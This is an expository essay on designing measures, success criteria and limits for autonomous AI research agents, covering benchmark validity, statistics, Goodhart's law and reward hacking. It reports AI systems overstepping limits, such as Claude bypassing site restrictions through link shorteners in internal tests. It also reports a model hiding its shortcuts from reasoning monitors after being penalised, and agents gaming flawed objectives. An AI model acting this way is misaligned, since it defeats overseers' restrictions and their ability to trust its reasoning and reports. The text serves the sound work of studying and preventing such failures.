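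Without a hint in the prompt, the five newest models handled this correctly in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Nearly all of these models' responses were correct when the prompt described the intervention and how people would use the predictions. So the company should at least tell an agent what decision the measure will inform.

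### What benchmarks leave out

With a published benchmark, the company would not have to invent its own measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well such benchmarks support the claims people make with them. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often used contested definitions. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Agreement between the reviewers was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall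 pattern.

Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure its parts separately, and keep unrelated skills from affecting the score. Designers should choose items that represent the whole task, explain the limits of any reused data, and check whether models saw the items in training. After scoring, they should report uncertainty, study the errors, and justify treating the score as a measure of the phenomenon.

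One of their examples shows how an item's origin can undermine a measure. Students take the AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on a benchmark that borrows AIME questions is therefore weak evidence of performance on problems with awkward numbers. The company would have the same problem if it tested pushback only on exam questions, because its users rarely object to exam answers.

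### A measure that an agent can use

A valid measure may still be useless to an agent that has to compare fifty training methods. The agent needs to detect small improvements, and a test such as "the assistant never gives in across all 400 questions" would hide them because nearly every method would fail. The lost-answer rate is better, since it moves by a quarter of a percentage point with each answer. The probability that the model assigns to its original answer is even more sensitive, since it might fall from 95% to 70% after an objection without the answer changing. But users never see that probability, so an agent could improve it a lot without changing any conversation.

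The time and money that scoring takes also limit the choice of measure. Fifty runs of 400 conversations make 20,000 transcripts. At two minutes each, a person would need about 670 hours to read them, whereas a program can match multiple-choice answers at almost no cost. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but models can game them, while free-text answers are more realistic but harder and more expensive to evaluate. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

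Then there is noise. If the true rate is 30%, the standard error of a score based on 400 answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{400}} \approx 2.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

That much noise would usually hide an improvement of two points. With separate samples of questions for each version, the company would need roughly 8,000 right answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A long search also makes a high score by chance more likely. If fifty methods had no effect at all and each were tested on a fresh sample of 400, the best would still score about 25% on average. Using the same questions for every version reduces the noise in comparisons, but it also gives the agent more opportunity to fit those questions.

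The measure also needs to leave room for improvement over the baseline. An agent has plenty to improve if the assistant loses 30% of its right answers, but if it loses only 1%, most of the differences between methods would be noise. The company could then make room by using harder questions or more persistent objections, but the test may become less like what ordinary users do. An assistant that withstands ten rounds of hostile argument isn't necessarily better at handling a single mild doubt.

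Finally, the measure should be hard to satisfy with a shortcut. If every tester objects with the same sentence, training can teach the assistant to stand firm only against that sentence. Having a second model write varied objections makes that shortcut harder to learn, but it takes more compute and adds noise.

Some of these requirements also improve validity. Removing noise usually does, because a score that changes from one day to the next can't track anything well, and closing shortcuts brings the score closer to the construct. Most of the conflict with validity comes from cost and sensitivity. Short, uniform tests with a fixed answer do better on both, but giving in happens in long, varied conversations that often have no right answer.

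The same pressure can affect which questions researchers give to agents. All the tasks with a computable target that Fei and colleagues collected came from papers that had improved or corrected a method, or extended earlier work to new conditions. A laboratory that insists on a score for every project could do more research of that kind and less on mechanisms or conflicting findings, without anyone deciding to.

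The company could use several measures. It could give the agent the lost-answer rate and the share of wrong answers corrected after every run, and have people rate a small sample of realistic conversations every ten runs or so. These ratings would be too slow and noisy to guide the search, but they would show whether the agent's scores still track what the company cares about. The readers need transcripts from the versions the agent has trained, because a score that ranks existing assistants correctly may not correctly rank assistants trained to improve that score.

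## Stating success criteria, limits and what the agent may change

A measure lets an agent rank two results, but the agent also needs to know what it may edit, how long each run may last and what counts as success. Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (March 2026), which Abdelmoneum and colleagues used as their example of favorable conditions, states most of this in three files. It is about the simplest complete specification of a research task.

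### Autoresearch

The task is to improve the code that trains a small language model. The file `prepare.py` prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The agent may rewrite anything in `train.py`, which contains the model and its training procedure. The researcher writes plain-language instructions in `program.md`.

The agent runs the usual loop of proposing a change, testing it and keeping or discarding it, with five minutes of training per round. Karpathy expects about a hundred experiments a night. Fortune (2026) reports that critics considered this little more than AutoML, the automated tuning that AI labs have used for years. But the agent can also redesign the model, and others have applied the loop elsewhere. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, applied it to transcripts of Quran recitation.

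The score is called validation bits per byte, and it measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on. The model reads text as tokens, which are typically a few characters long, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The cross-entropy for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) gives the calculation, which amounts to

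$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total cross-entropy in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. If the text has 1,000 tokens and 4,200 bytes, and the model averages 2.8 nats per token, the score is

$$\frac{1000 \times 2.8}{0.693 \times 4200} \approx 0.96$$

Lower bits per byte are better. Average loss per token would be simpler, but an agent could improve it by changing the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 2,800 nats over 1,000 tokens. A new tokenizer cuts the same text into 2,000 shorter tokens, and the model predicts the whole passage exactly as well as before. The total loss is still 2,800 nats, but the average falls from 2.8 to 1.4 nats per token. Bits per byte stay at 0.96 because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

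The five-minute limit keeps the scores comparable, but it narrows the question to what works best in five minutes on a particular machine. A method that reaches 0.98 in five minutes and then levels off at 0.95 will beat one that reaches only 1.00 in five minutes but would get to 0.90 in a day. In *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), the chip company Cerebras describes trying two models as the researcher. Both models' experiments favored lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, over more of the run. Cerebras takes their agreement as a sign that the finding is real, which it may well be, but the best schedule for a five-minute run may not be the best for a longer one.

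Cerebras also used the loop on a less tightly defined problem, running a large model in a fifth of its usual memory. The agent instead began investigating how much of the model was needed to keep 95% of its accuracy. It tested this by masking parts of the model, but the masked parts stayed in memory, so this saved no memory. Cerebras blames the loose scope and infrequent checks, but its two experiments involved very different problems, so they can't isolate the effect of scope. However, an evaluator that measured actual memory use would have given those runs no credit.

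### What a success criterion needs

Autoresearch keeps any improvement, however small. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure posted, a reader pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on Karpathy's chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed determines the random numbers used in training, so this gain was probably luck. To rule out such gains, a success criterion needs a baseline, a minimum worthwhile difference, an estimate of uncertainty, a stopping rule and a result that would count as failure.

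One run is not enough for a baseline. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the researchers ran an unchanged system three times on 51 tasks, and it passed 30, 30 and 31. The totals were close because the changes happened to cancel out, but 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs. The researchers estimated that if they ran 33 tasks once each, a gain would have to be about 25 percentage points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Running each task three times lowered this to 14 points.

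The smallest difference worth having depends on what the result is for. The chat company might decide that a new version is worth releasing only if it loses at least five percentage points fewer of its right answers. The 95% interval on its current 30%, measured on 400 right answers, is about 4.5 points either way. Suppose a new version abandons 25%. If the company treats the two measurements as independent, the 95% interval on the improvement is

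$$5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{400} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{400}} \approx 5 \pm 6.2 \text{ points}$$

This includes zero, so the company can't tell the fall from noise.

It can do better by testing both versions on the same 400 questions and comparing them question by question. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that only the questions on which two versions differ carry information about which is better. If *d* is the share of such questions and *n* the total number, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

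$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Suppose the new version keeps 30 answers that the old one abandoned, and abandons 10 that the old one kept. Then *d* is 10%, the test can detect a difference of about 4.4 points, and the improvement is 5 ± 3.1 points. But if the new version keeps 70 and abandons 50, the net gain is still 20 answers, *d* is 30%, and the improvement is 5 ± 5.3 points, which could again be noise. Asking each question several times also lets the test detect smaller differences. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

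*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. As a check, the paper compares two samples from a single model, since any difference between them must be noise.

### Searching and confirming

The company could require every change to pass a statistical test before the agent builds on it. *PACE* (2026) studied agents that modified themselves and kept any change that scored better. They kept an average of 13 to 21 changes per run. An audit that removed the randomness from the agents' answers classed 72 to 100% of these changes as false improvements. When changes had to pass a statistical test, the agents kept fewer than one per run.

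But a stricter rule for accepting changes doesn't necessarily give a better final result. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and compared several rules for accepting a rewrite. Over whole runs, the stricter rules they tested did no better than keeping every rewrite that scored higher. A strict rule presumably also rejects some small, real improvements.

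The scores from such a search are still unreliable, because the agent keeps whichever version was luckiest on the questions it used. In Hu and Tang's experiments, when the agent used 16 questions to select a version, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed this bias on average, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. So the agent can use a loose rule while it searches, as long as the company judges success on fresh questions.

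The company also has to limit how often the agent may try that final test. If an agent submits twenty worthless methods, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Autoresearch has no such limit. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a walkthrough of the code, notes that the instructions tell the agent to keep going indefinitely.

Finally, someone has to state which results would count as failure. Fei and colleagues found that agents often set conditions for disproof that no result could meet. The company could decide that the search has failed if the best method after 50 training runs gains less than five points on fresh questions. Such a failure wouldn't prove that training can't fix the problem, but the rule would stop the agent from presenting a two-point gain as a success.

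### Preregistration

Scientists who study people have a similar practice called preregistration. Before seeing the data, they file their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in a time-stamped record, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

Studies report far fewer positive results under these rules. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to declare that outcome in a public registry. In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results*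 (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found support for the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports.

Neither comparison was an experiment. Medical care improved over the same decades, which left new drugs less room to help, and psychologists may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. Still, the gap in psychology is so large that selective analysis and publication probably explain much of it.

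Some AI researchers now preregister too. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, froze each main prediction and its analysis code before running the test. Of 177 registered predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, and the rest held in part or could not be scored. Without the record, readers could not have known how many had failed.

A research agent can't usefully preregister each of a hundred experiments, because it chooses each one based on the last. Preregistering the final test makes more sense, but this only stops people from changing the measure after seeing the results. If the measure is poor, the agent will still spend the whole run optimizing it.

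### Limits and goals

An agent can trade one goal against another, but no gain should justify breaking a limit. If the company subtracted a penalty from the score for each use of private customer data, a large enough improvement would outweigh it. The robot researchers kept safety out of the score and accepted a new version only if it passed at least three more trials than the current one and did not have more unsafe trials.

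Some limits concern side effects, which the company has to measure as carefully as the goal. For example, it allows first-answer accuracy to fall by at most one point. If 5% of answers change between right and wrong from one version to the next, a test of 500 questions can reliably detect only falls of about 2.8 points or more. Detecting a one-point fall would take about 3,900 questions. With a smaller test, "no significant loss of accuracy" might mean only that the test was too small to detect one.

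Other constraints put data or systems off limits. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) rewrites the autoresearch task with separate headings for the goal, the evaluation and the constraints. The constraints forbid the agent from changing the evaluation code, the data or the tokenizer, and from installing new software. The instructions don't need to prescribe the research steps, and prescribing them can make results worse.

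In autoresearch, these limits are only instructions. According to the walkthrough, the agent could technically remove the time limit or rewrite the evaluation, but the instructions were enough to prevent this, at least for Claude on this task.

Evidence from later in the year suggests that companies shouldn't count on this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the unintended actions into four categories, and in two of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web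 access for its internal evaluations.

Technical barriers alone aren't enough either, since the link-shortening case involved one. The instructions should explain each barrier's purpose, for example by saying that the agent must not reach outside websites by any route. They should also tell the agent to stop and report when a restriction blocks its work, because an agent given only a goal may treat the restriction as another problem to solve. Even with these instructions, someone still has to check the logs.

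### The company's criterion

The company wants its assistant to lose at most 2% of its right answers, down from 30%. Because the true rate could be higher than the rate observed in a test, the company must see at most 12 answers lost in 1,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%. This leaves aside the correction for answers that change even without an objection. The company also wants the assistant to correct 90% of its wrong answers when the user gives a valid reason. With only 100 wrong answers to test, the measured rate would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way, so the company adds harder questions until it has 400.

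The agent's instructions could then read as follows:

- Change the training data and the training method as you like. Do not change the test or the judge, and do not train on test questions.
- You have 50 training runs of equal length. You may request the final test three times, and each time it will use two new samples of 1,000 questions that the old and new versions both answer correctly at first.
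- You have succeeded if the new version loses at most 12 answers in each sample, corrects at least 90% of its wrong answers when given a valid reason, and loses no more than one point of first-answer accuracy on 4,000 questions.
- If the new version stays within the accuracy limit and loses at least five points fewer right answers but misses a target, report a partial result. Report anything less as a failure.
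- If a restriction blocks your work, stop and report it.

This criterion is strict enough to reject some good methods. An assistant that truly loses only 1% of its right answers would pass on both samples about 63% of the time on any one attempt. The company could reduce that risk with larger samples, but each final test would cost more.

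## How optimizing a measure separates it from the goal

Even a strict success criterion works only if the measure still tracks the goal when an agent tries to improve the measure. Social scientists noticed in the 1970s that measures often fail to do this. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy, where a stable relationship between interest rates and the money supply had broken down soon after the authorities began to rely on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his conclusion that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

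Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that using an indicator to make decisions can damage the activity it measures as well as the indicator itself. If a school teaches to the test, the scores become a poorer guide to what its pupils know, and the pupils get worse teaching. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997, in an article on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a benchmark can still be useful after someone trains a model to do well on it. How much worse a measure becomes depends on why optimizing it separates it from the goal.

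### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a measure matches the goal imperfectly, for example because the measure is noisy. If a chemist tests 150 catalysts and picks the one with the highest yield, that yield was probably high partly because the catalyst is good and partly by luck, so it is likely to fall when the chemist repeats the experiment.

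*Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which the measure and the goal were correlated. For example, a program that predicts how strongly molecules bind to a protein may be accurate for ordinary drugs, but the top scorers among a billion candidate molecules can be so unusual that its predictions for them are unreliable.

In *causal* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality. But a model can learn to write longer answers without making them more informative.

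In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure for their own ends. For example, once hiring committees count citations, researchers can arrange to cite each other.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because the chemist's choice doesn't change the relationship between measured and true yield. But a researcher can often calculate in advance how much disappointment to expect from noise alone.

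### How much of a gain is noise?

In the model that *Goodhart Taxonomy* uses for the regressional case, a score *u* is the true value *v* plus noise *x*. Suppose an agent is comparing training methods, and *v* is how much better a method is than the average one. If *v* and *x* are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected value of a method that scored *u* is

$$E[v \mid u] = \frac{\text{cov}(u,v)}{\text{var}(u)}\,u$$

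The noise is unrelated to the value, so the covariance of *u* and *v* is just var(*v*), and the variance of the score is the sum of the two variances. This gives

$$E[v \mid u] = u \times \frac{\text{var}(v)}{\text{var}(v) + \text{var}(x)}$$

If true quality and measurement noise have equal variance across methods, then on average half of an apparent gain is noise, so a method that scores 6 points above the mean is expected to be only 3 points better than the mean.

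*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a researcher can simply apply the correction. When every method has taken the same test, the correction shrinks all the scores by the same proportion, so the top scorer is still the best choice. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose both standard deviations are 2 points, and one method scores 6. Another scores 5 on a test with ten times as many questions, which cuts the variance of the noise from 4 to 0.4. The expected values are

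$$6 \times \frac{4}{4+4} = 3.0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 \times \frac{4}{4+0.4} \approx 4.5$$

An agent that keeps the highest score would keep the wrong method.

Trying more methods increases how much luck inflates the top score, but only slowly. If 150 methods are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 5.3 points too high on average. With 15 methods it will be about 3.5 points too high, and with 1,500 about 6.7. Rerunning a single method with different random seeds and keeping the best score has the same effect.

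The search is still useful despite this kind of noise. If the true values of the 150 methods have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer will on average score 7.5 points above the mean, but its true value will be only about 3.7 points above it. Choosing by true value would give a method 5.3 points above the mean, so the search loses about 30% of the available improvement to noise. Reporting the 7.5 points as the improvement would also damage the result's credibility, because that figure is about twice the true one.

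### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed noise produces a lucky error of more than four standard deviations only about once in 30,000 tries. Other kinds of error are usually negligible but occasionally enormous. For instance, an evaluator might have a bug that awards full marks whenever the results file is empty. The bug doesn't affect most methods, but the first one to trigger it outscores every method that doesn't.

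Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much this difference matters. They call an error heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They then ask what happens to the expected true value when someone accepts only scores above a threshold *t*, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then with some further technical conditions

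$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[v \mid v + x \ge t] = E[v]$$

When the error has heavy tails, the most extreme scorers are no better than average, because a huge score is almost always due to a huge error. If the error has thin tails, as normal noise does, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without bound as the score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower true values among the top scorers.

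Developers commonly train chat models to score highly on a reward model, which predicts human ratings, and subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. They usually measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty fails if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves normally except that once in 100,000 answers it produces a string that the reward model scores at a million. Its average reward rises by 10 although its behavior has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true usefulness has thin tails, such a policy is no more useful than the original model.

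Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings were harder to interpret. A search for strings with extreme scores found none high enough to exploit in this way, although no search could cover every possible string. The reward models were small and dated from around 2023, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. An evaluator that runs an agent's code seems more likely to make rare, huge errors than a model that rates prose.

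Thin tails don't guarantee safety either, because the error may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for values more than one standard deviation from the average, but values closer to the average are scored with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every true value, yet almost all the very high scores belong to middling cases with large positive errors. Something similar could happen if an evaluator scored familiar methods accurately and unfamiliar ones badly.

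### When a proxy can mislead

A stricter test is whether a proxy could ever rank the worse of two options higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies this question for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, from rewards. The paper calls a proxy *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks the first strictly higher and the true reward ranks the second strictly higher.

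Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never strictly prefers a worse result. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. Weighting all three rooms equally can also fail. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, equal weights favor cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) over cleaning only the kitchen (worth 3). Roughly, a proxy can safely omit some tasks when all the omitted tasks together matter less than any one of the tasks it rewards.

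The main theorem covers policies that can choose their actions at random with any probabilities. On this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks them all equally. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, then wherever the policy can vary freely, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other. Allowing only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, since they can still vary in every direction.

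The result assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It also doesn't carry over to a finite list of policies, such as fifty trained assistants that an agent is choosing among. Skalse and colleagues prove that any such list with at least two policies that behave differently has a useful unhackable proxy that isn't simply a copy of the true ranking. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, so it doesn't help a researcher who lacks that reward.

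Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable because the robot could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover that behavior by accident. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs only if optimizing a reasonable proxy leaves the system worse, by the true reward, than a base policy it could have used instead. This definition is closer to what a company needs to know, since it can accept an imperfect assistant as long as training hasn't made it worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a proxy repaired with feedback cannot be hacked in this sense.

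### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the harm from an incomplete objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the proxy objective covers only some of them, and a limited resource forces trade-offs among all of them.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. The designers tell the system to optimize only ad revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. The table follows the example from an illustrative starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

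| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for the first half of the process. Optimizing it corrects a real imbalance, since the system started with too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting level.

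Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, every fixed, incomplete proxy eventually does this, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, which typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns. The other is that an attribute the proxy omits can fall very far. In the table it can fall only to zero, so the damage is limited.

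In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, paying more for those tasks draws effort away from the rest if the tasks compete for the employee's attention. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity or writing. In some cases the employer does better by paying a fixed salary with no bonus. But if doing one task makes another easier, a bonus for the first also encourages the second.

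A salaried teacher may still encourage curiosity because teachers often care about it. An agent working only for a score has no comparable reason to protect what the score leaves out. The economists' remedy is to offer a weaker incentive. For an agent, that would mean optimizing less, for instance by stopping the search early.

### The inversion problem

Even a score that covers everything that matters can mislead, because averaging may hide a serious failure. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) call it an inversion when a candidate gets a better aggregate score despite damaging a part that matters.

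An agent running GPT-5.5 had the task of improving the fire component of the Ecosystem Demography model, which simulates vegetation around the world. This component predicts how much land burns. The agent could use inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature, but it could not write rules for named regions or use latitude and longitude. The existing model predicts too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. The obvious fix is to add a term that lowers the predictions, but this can make them less accurate in boreal forests, which do burn.

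In one run, the agent produced two versions of the same kind of repair. The aggressive version had a slightly higher global score than the gentler one (0.6774 versus 0.6767), but it lowered the score for the boreal regions by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler one. On this evidence, a monitoring program outside the agent, with a second copy of GPT-5.5 as its judge, rejected the aggressive version and accepted the gentler one.

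Srinivasan and Paragiri's experiment doesn't quite support their claim that in an inversion the aggregate score ranks candidates in the wrong order rather than just being noisy. They also say that the gap of 0.0007 is within the noise, so the global score didn't reliably distinguish the two candidates. This is still dangerous for an agent that always keeps the higher-scoring candidate, and it may be common late in a search, when the remaining gains are small. They present the run as a single clean instance, so we don't know how often the problem occurs.

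An average can rank the worse of two methods first. Suppose a company tests its assistant in ten subjects, measuring how often it abandons right answers under pressure. One training method reduces that share by 2 percentage points in nine subjects but raises it by 10 in medicine. Another reduces it by 0.7 points in every subject. The first method has the larger average reduction, 0.8 points against 0.7, but the company should not release it because it makes the assistant much worse in medicine.

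The company could set a limit for each subject, but scores based on fewer answers are noisier. If the test contains 400 right answers, 40 per subject, and the assistant abandons about 30% of them, the standard error for one subject is about 7 points. The 10-point rise in medicine could easily be mistaken for noise. The company would need many more questions in the subjects where mistakes do the most harm.

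Srinivasan and Paragiri also argue that the agent shouldn't make the final choice. Their basic prompt already required regional checks, yet an agent working from it without the monitor found a real improvement that damaged the boreal regions. Adding a paragraph that encouraged the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields did not help. These results support an outside check, but a handful of runs can't establish how often one is needed, and one of their strongest candidates came from a run without the monitor.

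### Penalizing the evidence

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which a proxy improved while the behavior it was meant to track got worse. During a small training run, unrelated to any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The frequency of shortcut-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

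Anyone judging the penalty by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement, even though the behavior got worse. If the figures for signs and shares are comparable, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

This looks like the causal mechanism. Taking a shortcut tends to make a model write about it, so mentions of shortcuts are good evidence as long as nobody acts on them. But a model can reduce the mentions without changing what it does. In a comparable run after Google removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall in mentions. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, since the ordinary reward for solving tasks may have encouraged them anyway.

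The same could happen with research agents. If an agent's score depends partly on what a monitor finds in its notes, training on that score can make the notes less informative.

### How far to push

These results don't show that every proxy fails at every level of optimization. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues proves that a bad swap exists, but a search may not find it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result concerns what eventually happens, and their example begins with a real gain. Skalse and colleagues also cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing proxies that were deliberately flawed to test for reward hacking led to it in only five of nine settings.

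The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022 measured how a gain turns into a loss. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxies to imitate it, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When they picked the best of many answers by the proxy, a simple curve fitted the change in the gold score:

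$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants estimated from the data. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at *d* = α/β, so optimizing to twice the best *d* loses the entire gain.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned against extrapolating their curves because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy. That warning matters more now that research agents can read and edit code. Later work has tried to explain the decline instead of only fitting it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is a dependence between error and usefulness, but they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the 2022 reward models. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and usefulness are independent. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On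 the strength of goodhart's law*, describe other recent attempts to distinguish when optimizing a proxy helps the goal from when it harms it. Researchers can't yet use these theories to calculate a safe stopping point for a new task.

The researcher can't find the peak from the proxy score alone, so they need an independent measure, such as a held-out test, to decide when to stop. They can also revise the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can keep the true value rising if the person revising the proxy always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the system changes the world slowly enough between revisions. The proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources. If the system can also hold every omitted attribute constant at each step, repeated revisions lead to the best possible state. In practice, nobody can list everything that should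 stay constant, but limiting the most important side effects provides some of the benefit.

Capping the score protects against rare, huge errors because no bug can raise the score above the cap. But it works badly when rare, huge results are part of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

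A researcher can also use a *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of the options instead of taking the top scorer. Skalse and colleagues list it among the alternatives to maximizing reward. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 methods, and one gets the highest score by exploiting a bug in the evaluator. Taking the top scorer selects the exploit every time, while choosing at random from the top 100 selects it 1% of the time. If there is no bug, the random choice is worse on average. With true values and noise that both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer's true value would be about 4.6 points above average, compared with about 2.5 for a random choice from the top 100.

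## What research agents did with flawed objectives

In the weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026, Wen and colleagues built their measure carefully, but their agents still found several ways around its purpose. The experiment represents a problem people may face later, that of supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model represents the human supervisor and labels the training data. The agents had to bring a stronger model, the student, close to the accuracy it would reach with correct labels (its ceiling).

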